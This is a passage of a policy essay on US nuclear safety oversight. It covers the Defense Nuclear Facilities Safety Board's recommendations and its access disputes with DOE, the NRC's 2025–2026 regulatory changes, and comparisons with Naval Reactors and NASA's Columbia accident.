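Eggenberger had argued a few years earlier that the Board's advice was "stronger" than a regulator's orders, mainly because the Board worked directly with Secretary Watkins, who took safety seriously and had told his staff to cooperate. Advice can work that way, but whether it did depended on the Secretary. The Board also had an interest in the outcome, because some of the proposals would have abolished it.

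The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with the Board. As in 1987, it thought a regulator would cost too much and let outsiders interfere with weapons work. A last bill to put the plants under the NRC failed in 2000. The Board kept its role because a powerful committee supported it and DOE's leaders had lost interest in having a regulator instead. Nobody had tested whether a regulator would make a weapons plant safer.

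### Accidents and near misses under the Board's watch

In September 1994, during routine visits to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, reviewers saw that workers had broken the uranium storage rules, which limit how much material can be in one place to prevent a chain reaction. DOE and its contractor then checked further and found major problems in how the plant was run, and DOE cut back operations there. The Board followed up with Recommendation 94-4. It could not have ordered the cutback itself, but outside pressure worked quickly because DOE was willing to act.

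DOE was much slower at Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in New Mexico, where the country makes and tests plutonium cores for weapons. The Board had repeatedly documented safety problems there, including a risk of criticality accidents. In October 2012 a senior NNSA official sent an e-mail about "A…Train Wreck Coming at LANL," but NNSA did little until the following summer. The laboratory eventually stopped work at its main plutonium facility to fix the problems, and in 2017 it was still struggling to meet the Board's expectations.

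An internal NNSA report from 2014, obtained by the Center for Public Integrity, blamed the agency for leaving the contractor to manage the problem. NNSA called this policy "Eyes On, Hands Off." The episode is the strongest case for giving the Board more power, because the Board had identified the danger and NNSA, which could have stopped the work, chose not to. A regulator with the same information could have closed the facility earlier.

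The worst accident of these years began with waste from the same laboratory. Workers at Los Alamos had packed a drum with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter meant to soak up liquid. Nitrates can make organic material burn fiercely. On February 14, 2014, the drum overheated and burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Radioactive material escaped through the ventilation system, and about two dozen workers received small doses. DOE closed the repository for nearly three years.

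The Board had warned about this general type of accident long before. In its report on 1994, it described recent cases of bulging and ruptured waste drums as likely precursors of something more serious. But nobody at Los Alamos could have learned from so general a warning to keep wheat out of a particular drum. The accident also shows that a Board with more power could still easily miss a change in one packing procedure. In 2017 it had only ten experts stationed at five sites with tens of thousands of workers.

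### Is the Board worth its cost?

On June 29, 2017, the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately asked the White House to abolish or shrink it. Sullivan, a former Navy submarine officer, called the Board a "relic" of the Cold War that now added value only "on the margins." He argued that DOE had built up its own safety inspectors and could penalize contractors. He also said the Board's advice had imposed "myriad unnecessary" costs, but gave no examples. Abolishing the Board would save about $31 million a year.

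The laboratories had made similar complaints. In 2012 a National Academy of Sciences panel asked why the laboratories had to spend so much time and money worrying about the Board's inspections. A company that ran a weapons laboratory was paying the panel's chairman, Charles Shank, at the time. He and several former laboratory directors told Congress that the laboratories no longer needed special attention from the Board. At the same hearing, Eugene Aloise of GAO answered that the problems his auditors kept finding came from "ineffective oversight" by DOE and NNSA, not from too much of it.

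Sullivan's three Democratic colleagues rejected his proposal. Jessie Roberson, a former assistant secretary of energy, wrote that DOE's own recent troubles showed the need for independent oversight. Nearby communities, which would suffer from an accident but also depend on the plants for jobs, opposed the proposal too. They wrote to Sullivan through the Energy Communities Alliance (*ECA Update*), and a coalition of towns around Los Alamos also objected (Los Alamos Daily Post, *Regional Coalition Of LANL Communities Opposes Elimination Of Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety*).

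Three days before writing to the White House, Sullivan had also supplied evidence against his own case by signing a letter to NNSA about a uranium plant under construction at Y-12. The Board's staff had found that the plant's fire pumps might fail in an earthquake and that the plans called for the wrong kind of glass around some work stations. Such mistakes are cheaper to fix early, so the Board can sometimes save money even when its advice is expensive to follow. But nobody has compared the total cost of its recommendations with the harm they prevented, and that harm may be impossible to estimate.

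Criticism of how the Board managed itself was easier to support. In 2014 Sullivan, then an ordinary member, demanded that the chairman, Peter Winokur, resign over poor leadership and unhappy staff. Morale was even worse under Sullivan. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Chairman nuclear weapons oversight agency steps down amid internal turmoil* (2018), 17.9 percent of the staff had a high level of respect for their senior leaders, down from 23.4 percent in 2014. The Board ranked last for staff satisfaction among 38 small federal agencies.

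Some of these weaknesses have lasted. GAO found in 2025 that the Board's staffing plan did not assign responsibility for its goals or set deadlines for them. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) lists the Board's organizational health as a serious challenge. The Board depends on its reputation because it can only advise, so internal disorder probably does more harm there than it would at a regulator that can issue orders.

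Even so, the Board's inspectors have kept working, and they wrote 249 weekly reports on DOE's sites in fiscal year 2025, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026). When Congress failed to pass a budget for 2026 in time, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear work. Because its own inspectors had stayed on duty, the Board was able to tell the Secretary of Energy that some contractors had continued significant work with little day-to-day federal oversight (DNFSB, 2026). This undercuts Sullivan's claim that the Board merely repeats what DOE already does.

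### The recommendation that DOE refused

The Board's hardest test was at the Savannah River tritium facilities. Tritium gas is not very dangerous to breathe, because the body does not retain it. But if the gas burns, it turns into radioactive water vapor, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. The same amount of tritium then gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher. Hundreds of people work nearby, and a training building with a cafeteria is about 300 meters away.

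DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019) warned that an earthquake, a dropped crane load or a large fire could cause acute radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people. The facilities' own safety analysis put several of these accidents in a category with a yearly chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which ranges from 0.5 percent to about 40 percent. That range is too wide to give a good estimate of the true risk, but even a small chance matters when so many people could die.

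The Board had been warning about the danger since 1992. DOE had responded with better controls, but by 1999 it had downgraded some of them and others had proved ineffective. The Board complained, and DOE made improvements again, but by 2011 it had downgraded those too. The Board's advice made the facilities safer each time, but the improvements did not last.

In June 2019 the Board therefore formally recommended that DOE reduce the danger right away, install lasting protections, and prepare for many casualties. The immediate steps could include keeping less tritium in the buildings or fewer people near them. DOE rejected the whole recommendation in September. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the site-monitoring group SRS Watch, called this the first time DOE had rejected a Board recommendation.

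DOE said the facilities already provided adequate protection and that it was working on the Board's concerns anyway. The DNFSB (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation in December and noted that DOE's officials "did not dispute our technical analysis." According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the Board feared that DOE had refused because most of the people at risk were its own workers and contractors, not members of the public.

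DOE did not change its mind. NNSA's *Notice of Availability of the Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2020) justified the decision partly by citing a planned building, the Tritium Finishing Facility, which would replace an old one and withstand earthquakes. SRS Watch reported that the Board's staff reviewed DOE's own safety measures that June and criticized them.

Some progress continued despite the refusal. NNSA's *Annual Report on Ongoing Initiatives to Address the Progress and Status* (2025) lists new limits on flammable material and heavy lifting, better fire barriers, a full emergency staff and more frequent drills. The site also held a mass-casualty drill in May 2024, but the drill was too small to overwhelm the medical teams, which was the situation that worried the Board. DOE might have done some of this without the Board, but most of it closely resembles what the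 Board had asked for.

The larger protections will take much longer. NNSA does not expect earthquake-resistant sprinklers in two of the main facilities until about 2037. It paused the Tritium Finishing Facility to move money and staff to three other projects, which will make plutonium and uranium parts for weapons, and now expects the facility to open in fiscal year 2035. Those projects should also improve safety, because they will replace some old and dangerous buildings. But DOE had cited the Tritium Finishing Facility as a reason to refuse the Board's advice, and then postponed it to pay for work it considered more important. The Board could not reverse that decision, and in October 2023 it asked DOE for annual progress reports.

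## How can a separation be weakened without repealing it?

Congress has not repealed the 1974 law that created the NRC or the 1988 law that created the Board. But an overseer also needs information, members, a clear purpose and rules to apply, and officials can take these away one at a time. For example, DOE owed the Board a report on the Savannah River tritium facilities on April 4, 2026, and had not sent it by July. Officials made most of the changes so far in 2025 and 2026, and they usually gave reasons, some of them good.

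### Access to the weapons plants

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, an internal directive on how its staff should deal with the Board. ProPublica reported that DOE limited the Board's access to sensitive information, added legal hurdles for its staff, and told DOE officials to speak to the Board "with one voice." The order could also have removed 71 percent of buildings from the Board's jurisdiction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018). Those buildings held dangerous material but posed no risk to people outside the sites, and an NNSA official said the Board would still have some access to them.

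Although there was a case for concentrating a small agency on accidents that could reach the public, half of the Board's 41 technical reports had dealt explicitly with worker safety. Its technical staff also thought the order would exclude the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where a waste drum had burst four years earlier.

In the defense law for fiscal year 2020, Congress limited the Secretary's power to refuse the Board access and confirmed that the Board may see deliberative material, meaning the drafts and internal advice officials write before a decision. GAO also found that DOE had been wrong to claim the power to decide what the Board needed to see, as the DNFSB (2026) later reminded Energy Secretary Chris Wright. DOE replaced the order with a milder one, 140.1A. In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding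 in February 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* reported that DOE had refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

This arrangement still seemed to be working in July 2025, when Summers (2025), the Board's acting chairman, told Congress that DOE had refused nothing in the previous six months. In January 2026 Lee (2026), by then the only member, again reported no formal refusals, but she described long delays. One involved an underground laboratory in Nevada, where NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from DOE's rules on automatic fire suppression and the safety of people underground. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the matter, and in the meantime the leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The Board had lost the chance to advise before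 the decision, even though nobody had formally refused it anything.

On March 10, 2026, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office sent site managers a memorandum telling them to cooperate with any request within the Board's legal authority. If managers thought a request might fall outside that authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers. McConnell and Sosson also barred staff from giving the Board draft safety standards or other "predecisional" material.

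McConnell and Sosson gave several reasons. Field offices had complained that the Board's staff asked for more than the law allowed. Congress had given the Board authority only over defense nuclear facilities, not the rest of their sites, and had excluded the safety of the weapons themselves. The Board could advise but not direct operations. Finally, the President and the Secretary needed to protect their confidential deliberations. The last concern is serious because officials may write less frankly if they expect an outside agency to read their drafts.

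DOE disputes who decides what the Board needs to see, but it does not dispute the Board's basic purpose. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) traced the Board's creation to concerns about how well DOE was protecting workers and the public.

In its April 29 reply to Wright, the Board pointed out that the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary," and that the Secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties. On drafts, the Board noted that Congress had forbidden it to publish deliberative material it receives from DOE. Congress would have had no reason to do this if DOE could withhold all such material. DOE had accepted this reading in Order 140.1A, which was still in force, but McConnell and Sosson had written that their memorandum should override any existing orders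 that conflicted with it.

The Board has the better argument about drafts, since DOE took the same position in 2018 and Congress changed the law in response. DOE's position is stronger for buildings with no nuclear defense work, because those are outside the Board's jurisdiction.

In its July 10 report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months.

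| What the Board asked for | DOE's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Safety and operations reports from the Nevada site | Sent with information on other facilities blacked out |
| The Nevada site's schedule of work on safety analyses | Sent with information on other facilities blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant | The reports contain predecisional information |
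| To watch meetings on which buildings and equipment to upgrade | The meetings are predecisional and mostly concern other facilities |
| The technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules for two Pantex projects | The reviews are for internal use |
| To watch planning meetings for subcritical experiments | An internal review decided against inviting the Board |
| The schedule for subcritical experiments | The schedule goes beyond the Board's mission |

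In a subcritical experiment, scientists use explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board wanted the schedule so it could review the most hazardous work in advance.

NNSA had withdrawn access to the safety call and the Nevada reports by late January, so the March memorandum extended an existing practice. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) described a "recent trend" of denials, which the Board's staff met the Nevada office's lawyer to discuss that month. Some of the refusals may not matter, such as a blacked-out line about a warehouse, but the Board can hardly judge whether an exemption at Pantex is safe without the technical review that justified it.

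### The electrical testers at Pantex

The Board also listed requests that DOE had neither granted nor refused. The most important one concerned the electrical testers that Pantex workers use when they assemble, take apart or refurbish warheads. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. The testers also check that some of a weapon's safety components work, so a wrong reading could leave workers relying on a component that would fail.

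The Board's staff had asked for 33 documents: four from NNSA's headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia, the laboratory that designs many of a warhead's non-nuclear parts. NNSA took part in meetings about the testers in January and February. On March 11, the day after the memorandum was dated, it paused the review and withheld the documents while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject. Four months later it had still not answered the Board.

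DOE has an arguable point, because Congress excluded "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's work, and a tester touches both the plant and the weapon. But the next sentence of the law gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its own functions. The Board has long accepted that it does not oversee weapon design, but it does oversee the assembly and disassembly of weapons, and the plant's own safety analysis relies on the testers. The exclusion is therefore a weak reason to withhold the documents, even if NNSA could show that some questions about the testers belong to the weapon's designers.

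Wright had not answered the Board's April letter by July 10. DOE did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment on the July report, according to an article republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratory. The dispute was still in the news on November 23, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the missing Nevada reports, schedules and databases.

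### Empty seats

A President can also weaken an overseer by not nominating members, which requires no order or explanation. The Board fell to two of its five members in early 2025. A temporary rule let those two act as a quorum for one year, as the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a coalition of groups near the weapons plants, explained that September. Thomas Summers's term ended in October, leaving only Patricia Lee. Malone, in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, blamed both presidents and warned that the Board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January 2026.

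The Board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees, but it still had only one member in August 2026, according to SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). Lee alone signed that year's letters to Wright and Congress.

Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue formal recommendations, which the Secretary must answer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* also lists holding hearings and requiring reports from DOE as powers that depend on a quorum. The Board's roughly 130 employees can still inspect plants and write to DOE. The Board says it had delegated some of its functions to its staff and some of the chairman's powers to others, and Lee has continued to set deadlines for reports.

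Some DOE career officials used the missing quorum to explain why the department had not answered some of the Board's requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has. The empty seats did more harm than the law would suggest, because they gave DOE a reason to ignore powers the Board thought it still had.

The NRC, by contrast, has all five of its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving a cause, and Commissioner Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned that summer. The Senate filled the last vacancy in December, when it confirmed Douglas Weaver, who had worked at the NRC for 20 years, by 71 votes to 29. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democrats who supported Weaver, said that Weaver and the other commissioners must resist pressure from the Trump administration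 and that the industry's success "depends upon the credibility of its regulator," according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025).

### Can the President remove a regulator?

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the 1974 law still limited his grounds for removing an NRC commissioner. That protection probably no longer holds. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not give the same protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business practices. Trump had removed two Democratic members because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent.

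Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who answers to the public for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss them. He also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, because an agency free of the President may become more subservient to Congress. The AEC's history gives this some support, since its commissioners had legal protection from dismissal but the Joint Committee still pressed them to build reactors faster.

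The case did not concern the NRC, but the NRC also writes binding rules and penalizes companies that break them. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the President may now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The President could not lawfully have dismissed Thomas Murray for voting against the Fermi permit in 1956, but a commissioner who voted that way today would probably lack that protection.

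The ruling may matter less for the Board, since Congress never explicitly limited the President's power to remove its members. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect members of a body that exercises no executive power. Congress might therefore be able to give advisers stronger protection from removal than regulators, although the Court did not define the limits of executive power.

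### The NRC's new mission

People who want to change the NRC are responding to a real problem. The United States has finished very few reactors in recent decades, and demand for electricity is rising quickly, partly because of AI data centers. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* reports that even the NRC's defenders agree that smaller reactors need a new approach to licensing. Licensing delays are also expensive for applicants.

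Congress acted first, passing the ADVANCE Act with large majorities in both parties. The act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, reduced the fees for companies applying to build new types of reactor. In it, Congress also told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. These changes don't make the NRC a promoter. A regulator can work quickly without caring whether anyone builds the reactor, and unnecessary limits are by definition not needed for safety, but people disagree about which limits are necessary.

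President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. His goal was to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development."

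The new instruction revives Harold Price and William Mitchell's 1956 argument that one body should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. Congress rejected that arrangement in 1974. The President cannot repeal a law by order, so the NRC must still ensure adequate protection, whatever a reactor's benefits. But many of the NRC's decisions concern safety margins beyond that minimum, and the instruction could change those decisions.

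The White House has also taken more control over the NRC's rules. NPR (2025) reported that the commission must now send new reactor safety rules to the White House, where officials may edit them. The constitutional argument for this is much the same as Roberts's, that an elected President should be responsible for what agencies do. But the President who reviews the safety rules has also promised to quadruple nuclear power, so the White House now has the conflict of interest that Congress removed from the AEC.

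The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, disagrees that the agency has lost its independence. He told an energy conference in June 2026 that rapidly growing power needs require regulators to move faster (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). His distinction between independence and isolation is fair, because a regulator can listen to the White House and still refuse an unsafe reactor. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the NRC would do so until such a case arises.

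### What the NRC is changing

The order affects most of the NRC's work. By September 2026 it covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported an efficient NRC but asked whether anyone had studied the combined effect of so many changes.

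They were most worried about radiation. Since the AEC's time, nuclear companies have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), not just below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the ALARA requirements with fixed dose thresholds. The proposal would also let companies average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, apply for higher limits for the public.

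Scientists have long disputed whether very low doses of radiation cause cancer. Regulators have generally assumed that any dose, however small, adds some risk. At very low doses the added risk would be too small to detect among the many cancers with other causes, so the assumption is hard to prove or disprove. Trump's order called the models behind it unsound and criticized rules that protect people from less radiation than they get from nature. If the reformers are right, ALARA makes companies spend money reducing harmless doses, but if they are wrong, the change will cause cancers among workers that nobody will be able to trace to it. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for its evidence and for ten years of exposure records to compare with later ones.

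The NRC is also narrowing the work of its oldest outside advisory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress required in 1957 to review every power reactor application. A rule that the NRC announced on November 12, 2026, directs the committee towards safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Nieh said the change would use the experts where they matter most and help the NRC meet the order's deadlines, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

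The change would probably not have affected the committee's 1956 review of the Fermi reactor, because that reactor was novel. Three Mile Island is a better test because its reactor was of a familiar type when the committee asked in 1976 for more analysis of possible accidents. The new rule still covers emerging safety issues, so the committee might be able to make the same request today, but only if someone first recognized the issue as significant.

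Nilsen reported for CNN that the NRC also proposed large cuts in the hours its inspectors spend on safety, security, maintenance and radiation protection at existing plants. Reactors have become much more reliable since the 1980s, so fewer hours may be reasonable at some of them. But the NRC previously reduced inspections at Davis-Besse because it considered the owner a good performer, and then missed years of corrosion.

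### Reactors that DOE approves itself

On the same day in May 2025, Trump also ordered DOE to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories and aim to have them running by July 4, 2026. DOE chose eleven projects that August. Private companies would build and pay for the reactors, but DOE would authorize them under its own rules, without an NRC license.

DOE argues that these are research reactors under its control, not the commercial demonstration reactors that need an NRC license under the 1974 law. The difference between the two was always small, and it is smaller when a company hopes to sell the design it is testing. The Board cannot oversee these reactors, because Congress excluded facilities that do no defense work. DOE, whose mission includes getting reactors built, therefore also decides whether these are safe enough to run.

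The program has a better justification than speed alone. Small test reactors could serve as the kind of prototype that Harvey Brooks thought the Fermi project lacked, and reveal problems before anyone builds a large reactor near a city. They also contain much less radioactive material than large power reactors, so rules written for bigger facilities may be stricter than the danger warrants.

But the way DOE rewrote its rules makes them hard to trust. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, found that DOE had overhauled its safety directives for the new reactors, cutting requirements for security and environmental protection. DOE shared the new rules with the companies that would have to follow them, but didn't publish them until a month after Brumfiel's report. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, but outside experts had no chance to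 object before DOE and the companies began using the new rules.

DOE's approvals could also affect commercial reactors. Trump told the NRC to create a faster path for designs that DOE or the military had tested, and not to revisit risks they had already addressed. This avoids duplicate work if DOE's review was thorough, but otherwise the NRC could repeat DOE's mistakes in its own approvals. E&E News reported that someone from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, told the NRC to "rubber stamp" nuclear projects. The remark did not change the NRC's legal duties, but E&E News described significant upheaval at the agency in the following weeks.

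### Safety orders at the weapons sites

DOE can also rewrite its internal safety orders for the weapons plants without asking Congress. An October 2025 memorandum started Project Velocity, a review of roughly 80 orders. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), a deputy director of Los Alamos said the aim was to deliver "those things the nation needs more efficiently and effectively." The sites are trying to make new plutonium cores, refurbish warheads and replace old buildings at the same time.

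Delay at these sites can itself be dangerous. Wright has complained that burdensome rules slow construction while some weapons work depends on buildings that date to the Manhattan Project, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*. Savannah River's tritium workers would be safer if NNSA finished their new building sooner. The administration also thinks the country needs a stronger deterrent, and *The President's 2027 Budget* proposed another $3.6 billion for nuclear security.

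DOE released the first revised orders on August 13, 2026. By then it had renamed the project the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, as ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) noted. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 revised or canceled directives, while Murray and Kaptur counted 46 revised and four canceled. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presented the changes as an answer to three decades of complaints from Congress, GAO and the National Academies about the department's complicated rules. DOE said it had removed outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. Berkeley Lab likewise told its staff that modernization did not mean weakening safety management.

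On November 20, Murray and Kaptur asked DOE's acting inspector general to look into the department's rule changes. In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they wrote that DOE had eliminated standardized reporting of incidents and injuries and formal ways to resolve disputes. They also asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new language. DOE had acknowledged working with laboratory leaders, which is reasonable because they know which rules waste time. But contractors also benefit from weaker rules, so it matters who else had a say in the changes.

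The Board had little say in the changes. DOE used to circulate draft orders to its safety experts and the Board for comment, but it had stopped by March 2026. The Board asked for drafts of the changes and a briefing, and DOE missed the April deadline. DOE also withheld a memorandum on removing ALARA from all its rules and draft changes to its radiation protection regulation. In May, it added expiry provisions to several regulations. Because the March memorandum barred staff from sharing drafts, the Board could comment on a new safety rule only after it took effect.

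DOE has also proposed fewer outside checks on construction. Wright wanted to let lower-ranking officials approve projects of up to $300 million and to limit independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. Formal revision of the order governing these projects was on hold in March, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026).

The timing of these changes makes them more worrying than each would be alone. NNSA has called for urgency and a "production-focused mindset" in making plutonium cores, and its plan to increase output included possible cuts to safety analysis requirements. In the late 1980s, witnesses described production as the overriding measure of performance at the same plants.

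### Results so far

Some evidence suggests that licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished its safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. It began before Trump's order and mostly used the existing rules, which suggests the NRC could speed up without replacing all its regulations. Political pressure may also have helped.

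DOE's test reactors cannot yet provide much evidence about safety. If three reactors each ran for a year without a serious accident, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the accident rate at one per reactor per year, which would exclude almost no plausible rate. A quick start would show that DOE can approve reactors quickly.

The clearest effect so far at the weapons sites is less oversight. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that staff losses, which exceeded the gains from recent hiring, had led NNSA to cut back its oversight of nuclear material security. That security work concerns theft more than accidents, but NNSA also has to supervise contractors who now have more freedom under the revised orders.

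Recent incidents do not show whether the plants have become more dangerous. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant narrowly avoided two accidents in August 2026, according to a Board staff report described in ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). DOE released its revised orders that same month, so they probably did not cause the near misses. SRS Watch reported a fire with a radiological release at Savannah River National Laboratory on October 28, and said the Board had warned about fire suppression problems there. Fires and near misses also happened when the Board had five members and full access.

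A fair test would compare several years of accidents, injuries and radiation doses before and after the changes. If DOE has stopped collecting incident and injury reports in a standard form, as Murray and Kaptur fear, that comparison will be much harder.

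## Is separation necessary for safety, and is it enough?

The changes of 2025 and 2026 would matter less if a program could be safe without an outside overseer. The US Navy's reactors suggest that it can. Neither the NRC nor the Board has authority over them. One organization, Naval Reactors, develops the reactors, has them built, sets their safety rules and checks that crews and shipyards follow those rules.

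### Naval Reactors

According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), Naval Reactors had 97 reactors running at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. In that time it had no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed anyone's health. By the 3/*n* rule, each reactor's annual chance of an accident is probably below about one in 2,500. The comparable upper bound for civilian reactors since Three Mile Island is one in 1,300.

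These figures come from the program itself, which also decides what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, and counts neither as a reactor accident. But investigators thought the *Thresher*'s reactor had probably shut down after a pipe failed, leaving the submarine without the power to reach the surface. Naval reactors are also smaller and simpler than those in power plants. Even so, few organizations have run dangerous machines for so long with so little harm.

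Hyman Rickover took charge of the Navy's new nuclear power branch in 1948 and led the program for more than 33 years. He worked for both the Navy and the AEC. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved this arrangement in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). One person directs the program in both the Navy and DOE, must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years. The President must approve the appointment, and the secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end it early only if both agree. Under a later law, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through the head of NNSA but may also go to the Secretary directly (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*).

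The director's long term in office is a reason to care about problems that develop slowly. A director who approves a doubtful design may well still be in charge when the ship goes to sea, whereas most secretaries of energy leave within about four years. But a bad director would also be hard to remove.

Naval Reactors' headquarters is a technical authority, an office that writes the engineering requirements and decides whether anyone may depart from them. Its staff make all the major technical decisions about design, maintenance and training, and its representatives watch the work at laboratories and shipyards. Every officer in the program must pass a headquarters examination to qualify as an engineering officer, and anyone who commands a nuclear-powered ship must first complete a course there.

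Rickover also taught that a person can delegate responsibility but never get rid of it, and that unless you can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, "you have never had anyone really responsible." This is an argument against outside overseers as well as committees, because an operator and a regulator can each blame the other for an accident.

The program has unusually strong reasons to be careful. A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor and depends on it for air, water and heat. A breakdown at sea is a military failure as well as a safety failure, so safety and production conflict less than they did at Savannah River, where every repair reduced the country's tritium production. Nuclear-powered ships also visit more than 150 foreign ports, and one serious accident could close many of those ports to them.

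Outsiders do check some of the work. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments test for radioactivity around the ships and their bases, and they inspect the program's laboratories under ordinary pollution laws. The NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have reviewed new naval reactor designs, but only as advisers, and no outside agency can refuse a naval reactor a license. GAO, which had criticized the weapons plants for years, examined Naval Reactors' facilities in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

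The weapons plants make a good comparison because they belonged to the same agencies as Naval Reactors and did not need licenses either. Self-regulation produced very different results in the two programs, in large part because of who understood the technology. At Naval Reactors, government engineers directed the contractors, whereas at the weapons plants DOE relied on its contractors' expertise.

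### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to copy part of Naval Reactors after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch on January 16 and hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had been responsible both for flying the shuttle and for deciding whether it was safe to fly.

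NASA was then trying to convince the White House and Congress that it could build the International Space Station on schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the agency had set February 19, 2004, as the launch date for an important section of the station. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many employees said there was, and the investigators thought the evidence supported the employees.

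In October 2002 a chunk of foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. Managers asked engineers to find the cause but let the deadline slip until after two more launches, the second of them *Columbia*'s. NASA's headquarters safety office gave the program a reason to keep flying by presenting an estimate of a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off there again, although nobody had fixed anything. The investigators later calculated that foam had come off that part of the tank on about 10 percent of all missions.

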